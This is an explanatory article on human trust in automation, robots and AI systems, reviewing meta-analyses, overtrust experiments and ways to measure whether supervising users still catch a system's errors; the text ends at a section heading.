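# Robot-related and human-related factors in trust, and which of them an AI developer may legitimately adjust

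## Trust, reliance and the user who supervises the system

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, includes research on trust in automation. Researchers ask why a pilot believes an autopilot, why a factory worker switches off a controller that works and, more recently, why someone accepts what an AI system writes. They sort the causes into features of the machine, traits of the person and circumstances of the task. A developer controls many of these, and can make a system fail less often or just give it a warmer voice. Either change might raise trust, but only reducing failures gives people a better reason to trust the system. The difference matters most when the user's job includes catching the system's mistakes.

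### An attitude and a behaviour

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does: following the system's output, accepting it or leaving it unchecked.

Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, while a clerk with a hundred forms to clear by noon may accept answers he doubts. Researchers therefore can't infer how often people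 check a system from a trust questionnaire, or what people think of it from a log of accepted outputs.

Other definitions place trust elsewhere along that chain. The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. This willingness is an intention, and it already includes some readiness to stop monitoring. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 robot experiments from 2018 and 2019 and found no agreed definition. One of the most common definitions they found describes trust as a kind of reliance. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles, of which ten gave no definition and only six used Lee and See's. Two studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured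 different things.

### How much trust a system deserves

A system's trustworthiness is how well it deserves trust for a particular task. Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. Lee and See plotted a person's trust against the machine's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below the diagonal (undertrust, which they call distrust).

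A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in the cases that matter, so Lee and See added two measures. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who trusts a nearly perfect system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust follows the particular function in use and the current conditions. Suppose a driver-assistance system works well on motorways and badly at unlit junctions. A driver whose one general opinion of the car is correct for the journey as a whole will trust it too much at the junctions.

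The graph simplifies trustworthiness to capability. Elsewhere in the review, Lee and See list three kinds of evidence that trust can rest on: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended). A capable system can still be untrustworthy when used outside its intended purpose, as when someone uses a motorway autopilot in a town.

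Poorly calibrated trust causes harm by affecting how people use automation. In the standard terms, introduced by Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse is relying on automation too much, which can include failing to monitor it, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a clear case of overtrust leading to misuse. On June 10, 1995, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the error to an antenna cable that had come apart. About 52 minutes out of Bermuda, the satellite navigation receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and stopped correcting for wind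 and current. The officers had ample chances to notice. One saw a buoy on the radar and assumed it was the one he expected. He did not confirm this because the console display led him to think he didn't need to. The officer on the next watch could not find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it. Lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead, and he did nothing. Checking a separate positioning system, which he knew was accurate in that area, would have exposed the error.

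Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The investigators named overreliance as a cause, along with the cruise line's poor training and design faults in the bridge system, so the officers were only partly responsible for their misplaced trust.

Disuse causes less physical damage than misuse. In Lee and See's example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced the gains the controllers could have brought.

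But trust can be high without being overtrust, or low without being undertrust. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which statistically pools earlier studies, describes two military robots that illustrate this. One was a bomb-disposal robot whose unit named it Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts, the American medal for wounded soldiers. Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle* quotes a sergeant who worked with it as saying that it always got the job done and kept going after detonations in front of its face. His trust was high, but it followed a good record. His next remark comes closer to overtrust. Talon once broke down on a mission, and an explosion destroyed the robot that replaced it. The sergeant said it was as if Talon had known that something bad would happen.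 A crew that took the next breakdown for a warning would be relying on an ability the robot did not have.

The other robot, SWORDS, carried a machine gun. Three went to Iraq in 2007. According to Hancock and colleagues, soldiers never used them in the field because the robots' unexpected movements had made soldiers distrust them. Other accounts differ. Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported that senior Army leaders had kept the robots in fixed positions for safety reasons. An Army official said that the turret had moved without a command, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, quoted another official as saying that a division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but not yet with the gun in combat. Shay added that the Army never stated publicly what had happened. Some distrust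 is reasonable when a turret carrying a machine gun moves without a command. Calling the decision undertrust would require evidence that the robot was safe enough to patrol, and none of these accounts provides it.

### Robot, human and environment

Hancock and colleagues used earlier literature and advice from subject experts to sort the factors that might affect trust into three groups, each with two parts. These factors are candidates, so a factor's inclusion is not evidence that it affects trust.

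| Group | Part | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Performance | reliability, failure rate, false alarms |
| Robot | Attributes | human-like appearance, personality, physical closeness |
| Human | Abilities | experience, attention, workload |
| Human | Characteristics | personality, attitude to robots, general readiness to trust |
| Environment | Team | culture, shared understanding of the job |
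| Environment | Task | type of task, complexity, other tasks at the same time |

For a developer, the most important distinction among robot-related factors is between performance and attributes. Changing a performance factor changes how or how often the robot fails, whereas changing an attribute can leave its failures unchanged. Anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine human features or seeing human qualities in it, counts as an attribute. Sgt. Talon's medals are an example of people seeing human qualities in a robot.

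In their 2011 study, Hancock and colleagues covered only robots. They left out decision aids because robots move about and act on their surroundings, and they noted that few if any researchers had directly compared trust in robots with trust in other automation. Their classification fits an AI system without a body well enough, with error rate under performance and name, voice and tone under attributes. It is much less certain that the numerical results from robots apply as well to such a system.

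### The user whose job is to doubt

A supervising user is a person whose job includes noticing and correcting the system's errors. Examples include a driver using driver assistance and a clinician who reads an AI result before making a diagnosis. De Souza and colleagues give AI-generated diagnoses as a case where people remain accountable for the decision. A programmer supervises when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, asks for approval before it deletes a database. Raters are less visible supervisors. Developers pay them to compare a model's answers and mark the better one, then use those judgements in preference training, which trains the model to produce outputs that raters, or a model of them, approve of. An error that a rater misses can become part of what the model learns to produce for everybody, whereas the harm from a driver's missed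 error is limited to that road.

The driver's role has the longest public record. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Tesla promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to people in their eighties and nineties. The software can change lanes and make turns, but it still requires a driver to monitor the road. A lawyer quoted in the article objected that older drivers might want the system because of slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems, and that these same problems make them a poor backup for it. In September 2026, a Democratic lawmaker pressed the US road safety regulator to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026).

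A 2019 crash in Florida shows how serious the consequences can be when a driver fails to supervise an automated system. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, when his phone distracted him and his car hit a parked car at more than 60 miles an hour, killing a woman and injuring her boyfriend. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025). He had believed that the car would warn him and brake. The jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jurors found that McGee had a duty to watch, but they also blamed Tesla for doing too little to stop drivers from using the system improperly. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal.

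Part of what companies do here is what Parasuraman and Riley called automation abuse, in which designers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. Often the remaining task is to watch a system that seldom fails.

Doubt is a safeguard in these roles because it prompts people to check. Hancock and colleagues note that the less people trust a robot, the sooner they intervene, and that someone who trusts it a great deal may ignore it for long periods and then struggle to pick up the situation again. Lee and See observe that trust "supplants supervision" when direct observation becomes impractical. This is convenient for a manager who cannot watch every employee, but a supervising user is there to provide that supervision. Suppose a system gets 5 outputs in 100 wrong and a checker catches 4 of the 5 errors. If a change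 in the system's tone relaxes the checker, who then catches only 2, the number of missed errors rises from 1 to 3 even though the system is no less accurate.

Users can doubt a system too much. Hancock and colleagues point out that an operator who watches the robot too closely neglects other work, and a clinician who redoes every reading from scratch gains little from the AI. Doubt is useful when it is specific in Lee and See's sense, so that users doubt the system most where it performs worst.

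A customer who uses a retailer's chatbot has no duty to supervise it. If she asks which tent is waterproof and trusts the answer too much, she may buy one that leaks. But finding the chatbot's errors is the retailer's job, and no patient, pedestrian or later user depends on her to catch them. Giving the chatbot a charming manner might still manipulate her, which is a separate objection, but it would not remove a check that protects other people.

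### Reading r and d

Studies of trust mainly report two statistics. One is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two measurements move together. If r between experience and trust were 0.30, people one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average in experience would score, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above average in trust.

The standardised difference, Cohen's d, compares two groups:

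d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

If users of one version rate their trust at 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, users of another rate it at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d = 0.5. Hancock and colleagues treat a d of 0.20 as small, 0.50 as medium and 0.80 as large. For r, the corresponding values are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40.

A correlation does not show what causes what, since people who already trust robots may seek out more experience with them. A difference between groups can support a causal claim if the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. In Hancock and colleagues' figures, a positive value of either statistic means more trust, but not necessarily better calibrated trust, since a large d might reflect a correction of undertrust or the start of overtrust. The robot studies they pooled measured trust almost entirely by asking people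 about it once, after a single interaction, which does not measure how many errors those people would have caught.

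## How strongly performance, appearance and the user's traits predict trust

Reviews disagree about how strongly a machine's performance, its appearance and the user's traits predict trust. The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues is the source of a common summary of the research on robots, which is that performance affects trust most, appearance less, and the user's traits hardly at all. Their tables support this summary, but some of the figures are based on very few studies. Later reviewers found that the user's traits matter a good deal, and in one large review of trust in AI, human-like qualities predicted trust more strongly on average than performance did.

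### The 2011 figures

Hancock and colleagues collected 29 empirical papers on trust in robots, published between 1996 and 2010. Ten contained correlations that they could pool, and eleven contained differences between experimental groups.

| Factor | Average r (95% interval) | Studies | Average d (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 (none given) | 2 |
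| Robot attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Human factors | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 (none given) | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

The 95% confidence interval is the range of averages that are plausible given the data. If it includes zero, there may be no relationship.

Performance has the highest average in both sets of studies, but its lead over attributes is much smaller in the experiments. For two groups of equal size, a standardised difference converts to a correlation by the formula

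r = d / √(d² + 4)

which turns 0.71 into 0.33 and 0.47 into 0.23. On the same scale, then, performance beats attributes by 0.34 to 0.03 in the correlational studies and by 0.33 to 0.23 in the experiments. One possible reason is that an experimenter who studies appearance can make two robots look very different, whereas the people in a correlational study may all have met much the same robot.

The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies. Their results are close (0.71 and 0.74), but Hancock and colleagues say that having so few studies may make the figure unstable. If the 554 people in those studies were split evenly between conditions, sampling error alone gives the average a range of about 0.54 to 0.88, which overlaps the range for attributes.

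The evidence behind the figure for human factors, −0.02, is weaker still. It comes from two studies, which found effects of +0.01 and −0.88, one negligible and one large. A plain average would be about −0.44. To produce −0.02, the first study must carry about 97 percent of the weight. If the weights followed sample size, the second study would have supplied about seven of the 202 participants. The figure is therefore not evidence that the user's traits make no difference. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the weak result may come from a shortage of studies.

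The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about the environment. According to the text, the correlational intervals for human factors and for the environment both include zero, but in the table the environment's interval runs from 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The relationship is small either way, but if the table is correct, it is probably real.

The performance correlation of 0.34, the best-known number in the paper, is also a poor guide to how strongly performance will predict trust in a particular robot, because it averages widely varying results. Sampling error accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation among the studies. The other 97 percent reflects real differences between them, perhaps in the robots, the tasks or the questions.

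### The user's traits after 2011

Five years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) widened the search from robots to all kinds of automation. It covered 30 studies with group differences and 16 with correlations. It reported the group differences as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples and is interpreted the same way. The average g was 0.53 for machine-related factors and 0.49 for human-related factors. The correlations differed more, at 0.41 and 0.16 respectively. Too few studies had looked at the environment to calculate an average.

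The experimental estimate for human factors rose from −0.02 in the 2011 review to 0.49 in the later one. The two reviews cover different machines, so the second is not simply an update of the first. Still, a change of that size suggests that the 2011 figure mostly depended on which two studies were available.

In the meta-analysis *Evolving Trust in Robots*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) extended the original review, kept its three groups of factors and identified significant individual factors within each. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) did the same for AI in the meta-analysis *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, using 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Every category they examined predicted trust: the user's characteristics and abilities, the AI's performance and attributes, and the task. They noted that some of the factors "have no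 bearing on AI performance". Hancock (2021) presented these results at a National Academies workshop in *Trust in AI*. He still called reliability critical, but described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare".

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, benchmarks a simulation against a table of correlations attributed to the 2021 robot review. Kalluri puts the evidence behind them at 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one passage and 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another, so anyone building on the correlations would need to check them in the original review.

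The most detailed breakdown of the user's traits is in Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, which pooled 592 effect sizes from 104 articles published by April 2023. The correlations below include a correction for imprecise measurement, so they are slightly higher than the raw ones.

| Factor | Corrected r | 95% interval | Studies |
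|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to technology in general | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 8 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 9 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 23 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 27 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 66 |
| Attitude to AI | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 20 |
| General readiness to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 12 |
| AI's performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 68 |
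| Experience with AI | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 24 |
| Age | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 22 |

Social influence here means a person's belief that people important to them think they should use the AI. It comes from the person's surroundings, but the person already holds it before seeing the AI work, as with the attitudes in the table.

The user's traits vary widely in how well they predict trust. Attitudes toward technology predict it strongly, and experience with AI predicts it moderately. Gender (0.04), education (0.01) and the big five personality traits (none above 0.11) barely predict it. A single average for "human factors" therefore depends on how many of the pooled studies measured attitudes and how many measured traits such as age.

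The 0.65 correlation for attitude to technology rests on eight studies that differ widely. Yu calculated that the true correlation should fall between 0.18 and 1.11 in 80 percent of settings, although no correlation can exceed 1. The relationship is very likely positive, but its size is highly uncertain.

### What reviewers count as performance

In Yu's table, performance comes below anthropomorphism. Much of this apparent reversal of the 2011 result depends on how the reviewers sorted the studies.

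Yu's performance category includes accuracy, consistency, how easy people find the system to use and how much they expect it to help them. Yu puts the quality of the AI's information in a separate category, although most developers would regard a wrong or vague answer as a performance failure. Merging the two categories, weighted by number of studies, gives about 0.27. Removing one outlying study lowers the figure for anthropomorphism from 0.32 to 0.28. With both changes the two factors are nearly equal, and their intervals overlapped even before the changes. The thesis shows that human-like qualities can predict trust about as well as performance does, but not that they predict it better.

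Anthropomorphism in these figures means the perception that an AI has human qualities. A person who likes a system may therefore both see it as more human and trust it more, without either causing the other.

The same trouble with categories affects a newer review of robots. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, took up the robot literature where the 2011 review had stopped and pooled 36 effect sizes from 21 studies. After they removed four outliers, the overall average was g = 0.33. They then grouped the studies by what made the person vulnerable:

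- relying on a robot of uncertain competence: 0.49
- giving a robot personal information: 0.26
- playing a game with money at stake: 0.26
- standing close to a large, heavy robot: 0.13

McKenna and colleagues conclude that studies of robot performance were the most likely to find increases in trust. But differences as large as those between the four averages would turn up by chance about half the time (p = 0.53). Also, most of the comparisons behind the performance average of 0.49 did not vary how well the robot did its job. Instead, researchers compared a steady gaze with an averted one, a robot with a tablet, or a male or female voice with a baseline voice. Under the 2011 classification, these are attributes rather than performance. One team compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not and found a very large effect of 3.03, but McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier.

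Li, Lai and Wang (2025) come closest to the developer's question in *From Tools to Agents*. They looked for "engineerable" characteristics, which are features of an AI system that its makers can change so that people accept it more readily. Their 287 effect sizes come from experiments that compared an AI with a human in the same job, so they measure acceptance of AI relative to a person. Acceptance is related to trust but can depend on other things, such as cost or resentment at being replaced. On average, people slightly preferred the human (d = −0.15).

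The features a developer can engineer differed in how they related to acceptance. Acceptance was 0.475 standard deviations higher where people saw the AI as more capable than humans at the task, the strongest result for any feature in the analysis. It was 0.376 lower where the AI looked or talked like a person. Reliability, meaning a low error rate, made no detectable difference (−0.078, p = 0.28), even though reliability and capability are both part of performance as the 2011 review defines it.

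The studies compared differed in many other ways, and only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved a human-like AI, so it is hard to say whether Li and colleagues contradict Yu on anthropomorphism. One analysis tests whether people who see an AI as human trust it more, while the other tests whether a human-like AI does worse than a real human.

### Stated trust and behaviour

In many of the pooled studies, people filled in a questionnaire about the system and then another about their trust in it. People who like a system tend to rate it well on both. Yu split the performance results in two ways that bear on this problem.

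Performance correlated with trust at r = 0.28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude, and at 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour, such as following the AI's advice. The average correlation was 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments. An r of 0.15 corresponds to a d of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found in their two experiments.

Both gaps are in the direction one would expect if questionnaires exaggerate the effect of performance, but neither was significant in Yu's meta-regression, which tested whether the type of study explains the differences between results. The type of study did make a significant difference for experience with AI, which correlated with trust at 0.47 in correlational studies and only 0.09 in experimental ones. For age, even the direction of the result differed between measures. Older people reported slightly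 less trust in AI than younger people (−0.06) but behaved as though they trusted it slightly more (0.13).

Stated trust predicts behaviour to some extent. Yu reports a correlation of 0.26 between the two, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.48. Stated trust accounts for about 7 percent (0.26 squared) of the variation in behaviour, so a developer who learns that a new feature raised trust scores has learned little about whether people will accept more of the system's output.

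Yu found that people who trusted the AI more did worse at the task (r = −0.38, across four effect sizes from two articles), which matters a great deal for a user supervising an AI. In one article, participants planned meals with an AI's help, and those with more trust relied more on its wrong predictions. In the other, participants classified items, and those with more trust got more of them wrong. Yu advises caution, since so few studies had measured task performance and the result surely depends on how often the AI is right, as more trust could hardly hurt performance if the AI never erred.

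### Why a larger effect size is not a stronger cause

An effect size depends on how far the researchers varied the factor, as well as on how strongly people respond to it, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which factor matters most.

Suppose that trust rises by b points for every percentage point of reliability, and that people who see the same system differ in their trust with a standard deviation of s. An experiment with two levels of reliability will then find

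d = b × (higher reliability − lower reliability) / s

Suppose trust rises by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale for each percentage point of reliability (b = 0.02), and s is 1. An experiment comparing a system that is right 60 percent of the time with one that is right 95 percent of the time would find an effect of 0.02 × 35 = 0.70, almost exactly the 2011 figure. An experiment comparing 90 percent with 92 percent would find an effect of only 0.04, even though people respond to reliability in the same way in both. If a friendlier voice added 0.3 points of trust, it would look like a minor influence compared with reliability in the first experiment, but the main one in the second.

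Correlations have the same weakness. If the systems in a survey vary in reliability with a standard deviation of SD, then

r = b × SD / √(b² × SD² + s²)

With the same b and s, a spread of 15 percentage points gives a correlation of 0.29, and a spread of 1 point gives 0.02. Spread affects the correlations for the user's traits in the same way. A study whose participants are all students between 19 and 22 will show almost no correlation between age and trust, even if age does affect trust.

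An experiment with language models shows the problem in real data. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* is the kind of study that could settle a dispute between competence and charm, because it covers both, each at a minimal, a medium and a maximal level. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), competence had by far the larger overall effect on trust. But nearly all of it came from the first step:

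| Change | Rise in trust from competence | Rise in trust from warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal to medium | 1.97 | 0.54 |
| Medium to maximal | 0.34 | not significant |
| Minimal to maximal | 2.31 | 0.60 |

Competence affects trust more than warmth does over the full range, but moving from minimal to medium warmth has a larger effect (0.54) than moving from medium to maximal competence (0.34). Many developers face roughly this choice, because their model is already competent, further gains are expensive, and nobody has yet worked on its manner. For them, warmth may well be the cheaper way to raise trust.

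Users are also unlikely to notice small differences in reliability. Suppose someone checks every output of two systems to find out which is more reliable, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. They would need about 20 outputs from each system to distinguish 60 percent reliability from 95 percent, but roughly 3,200 from each to distinguish 90 percent from 92 percent. Few users will ever check that many, so the smaller difference is unlikely to affect their trust. Yet the less reliable system would make 20,000 more errors over a million outputs, so a factor with a negligible effect on trust can still have a large effect on how much trust a system deserves.

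### How far performance dominates

The evidence supports a narrower version of the 2011 finding. Differences in machines' performance affect trust when they are large enough for people to notice, and in the reviews of robots and automation, no group of factors has a higher average association with trust than the machine's own characteristics. The competence results for language models fit that pattern. The evidence does not support the broader claim that performance outweighs everything else for every AI system. Attitudes to technology and other people's opinions have much higher average associations with trust in Yu's data, and the effect of performance is modest in the experiments, which are the better test of cause.

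There is less pooled evidence on trust in language models than there appears to be. Yu's search ended before generative AI became a common research subject. The review by Li and colleagues includes general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, but it measures acceptance rather than trust. A chatbot developer who cites a meta-analysis as evidence that accuracy earns trust is mostly citing research on other machines.

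Even if the ranking were secure, developers would learn from it only how to change trust, not whether they should. Researchers have described this use of their work differently. *Evolving Trust in Robots* aims to "promote appropriate levels of trust". Kaplan and colleagues write that designers can build systems that elicit more or less trust "as they require", which leaves the choice with the designer. Hancock warned on a workshop slide that the model could increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems!"

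In the analysis by Li and colleagues, capability was the engineerable feature that predicted trust most strongly. They coded an AI as capable when people perceived it as more capable than humans. A company can create that perception by building a better system or by making bolder claims about its existing one. Both would count as capability in their data, but only the better system would reduce errors.

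Attitudes raise the same problem, and they are among the strongest predictors of trust. Yu recommends that organisations foster positive attitudes to technology among employees before introducing AI. That is sensible where staff are refusing to use a system with a good record. But a hospital might run such a campaign among the clinicians responsible for catching a diagnostic system's mistakes before anyone has measured its error rate. If the campaign works, the clinicians will trust the system more for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and the stronger the effect, the less carefully they may check its output.

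Improving reliability avoids this problem, though nothing in these figures guarantees that users' trust will rise in step with it.

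## Measuring whether users still catch the system's errors

A higher score on a trust questionnaire can mean either less undertrust or more overtrust, so it is the wrong target for a developer changing a system that people supervise. The developer needs to know how many errors those people miss, and can find out only by tracking what they do with outputs the developer already knows are right or wrong.

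Few researchers count in this way. Most of the robot experiments that Law and Scheutz surveyed used questionnaires, some of them never validated, and the few behavioural measures were too different to compare easily. Behavioural measures can also mislead if researchers treat them as scores to maximise. In one surveyed experiment, people cleared a table with a robot, and the researchers took fewer interventions as a sign of more trust. But a supervising user may intervene less because the robot is better or because the user has stopped watching it.

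### Two experiments with faulty robots

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people keep obeying a home robot after seeing it make mistakes. Forty people came one at a time to a house the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. In one condition it carried out their choices correctly and moved smoothly, while in the other it got a choice wrong and sometimes drove the wrong way. In both conditions, the robot then asked them to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log into the friend's account with a password it supplied.

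People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they did what it asked about as often as people who had met the robot without faults. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice when the robot asked them to. The type of task did affect compliance, for example whether its effects were reversible.

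*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) quotes the team's conclusion that the robot's erratic behaviour "had no impact" on compliance. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If each condition had 20 people, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 68 percent to about 25 percent in the share of participants who poured the juice, and a lower chance of detecting any smaller fall.

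It is also unclear whether the compliance reflected trust in the robot. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, reviewed the participants' written explanations. Twenty-six people said, in effect, that they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been trusting the university.

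Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an apparent emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it guide them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led people into the wrong room and went round in circles. Once a volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot stood outside the room and pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway the volunteer had come in by, and all 26 people followed its directions.

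Computerworld reported that in smaller follow-up trials, five people who had seen the robot break down still followed it. When it pointed to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two people followed its directions and two stayed beside the robot.

In the main result, it isn't clear that the 26 made a mistake, because the back exit was a real way out. Washburn and colleagues add that only a third of the participants had noticed the other doorway, so most had no obvious alternative to the robot's directions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) reports that the researchers also suggested the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The dark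 room is better evidence of overtrust, since the direction was plainly wrong, but that evidence comes from a handful of people.

People often follow a robot's guidance. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), 112 people faced an unexpected smoke alarm, and about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

Refusal is just as hard to interpret. When Washburn and colleagues had a delivery robot lead students through a library and stop at an emergency exit, nobody opened the door, but several students had no idea the robot might need it open. Asking people afterwards whether they acted out of trust doesn't help much either. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that participants in such experiments typically agree that they complied because they trusted the system.

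The library study also contains a small example of a change that a developer would miss by looking only at trust ratings. On another route, the robot stopped beside an emergency exit, and the researchers later asked who had noticed the door. People noticed it in 6 of the 14 trials where the robot only made sounds, but in none of the 6 where it spoke. Yet the average rating for "the robot is trustworthy" was 4.0 out of 5 in both versions. There are too few trials to rule out chance as the reason fewer people noticed the door when the robot spoke.

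### Low trust, high reliance

The same gap appears in AI that gives advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and concludes that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall by as much. The evidence for this is limited, because only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors and then measured reliance, which fell less than the trust ratings did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected stated trust more than it affected reliance.

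*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Those whose chatbot had been wrong every time rated it 2.5 out of 7, yet followed it in 61 percent of the final conversations.

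Students had some reason to follow the chatbot on the final question, since it was the one each felt least sure about and the chatbot might by then be arguing for the right answer. Their ratings also mostly rose and fell with their reliance, so the ratings were of some use. Later experiments ended on a question that participants felt confident about, which may be why the summary figure for people who had feedback is much lower. They followed an always-wrong chatbot 21 percent of the time and an always-right one 67 percent of the time.

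Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong chatbot 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent of the time. They could not tell which kind they had, even after talking with it at length. Many users who supervise a system also lack timely feedback. A clinician, for example, may not learn that a reading was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

People can also rely on a system for reasons unrelated to trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought human experts were more dependable than AI but turned to AI more often, partly because nobody would judge them for asking. One student knew that AI made mistakes but admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." A survey of that student's trust would have falsely reassured the developer. These cases fit the weak correlation between stated trust and behaviour that Yu found in pooled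 data.

### Counting accepted errors

To judge reliance, a tester has to know whether each output was right. There are then four cases:

| | User accepts | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | correct acceptance | needless override |
| Output is wrong | undetected error | catch |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. As rates, these are

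over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs overridden / all right outputs

Measuring acceptance separately for the system's correct and incorrect outputs matters because errors are usually rare. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, a user who accepts everything will also be right 95 percent of the time, but will have accepted every error, which is an over-reliance rate of 100 percent. A dashboard that tracks how often users agree with the system would give this user a perfect score.

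Few researchers have properly measured whether users still catch a system's errors. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 papers that met their criteria among 729 search results. They excluded some papers that recorded only agreement, accuracy or switching. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so this research provides little evidence about how an experienced radiologist or programmer behaves.

Twenty also used a sequential procedure, in which a person typically answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. This separates people whom the advice persuaded from people who already agreed with it. But a reviewer at work usually sees the AI's draft from the start. Answering first may make her more critical than usual, so a test meant to predict errors at work should present outputs the way the product does.

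### Discrimination and willingness to object

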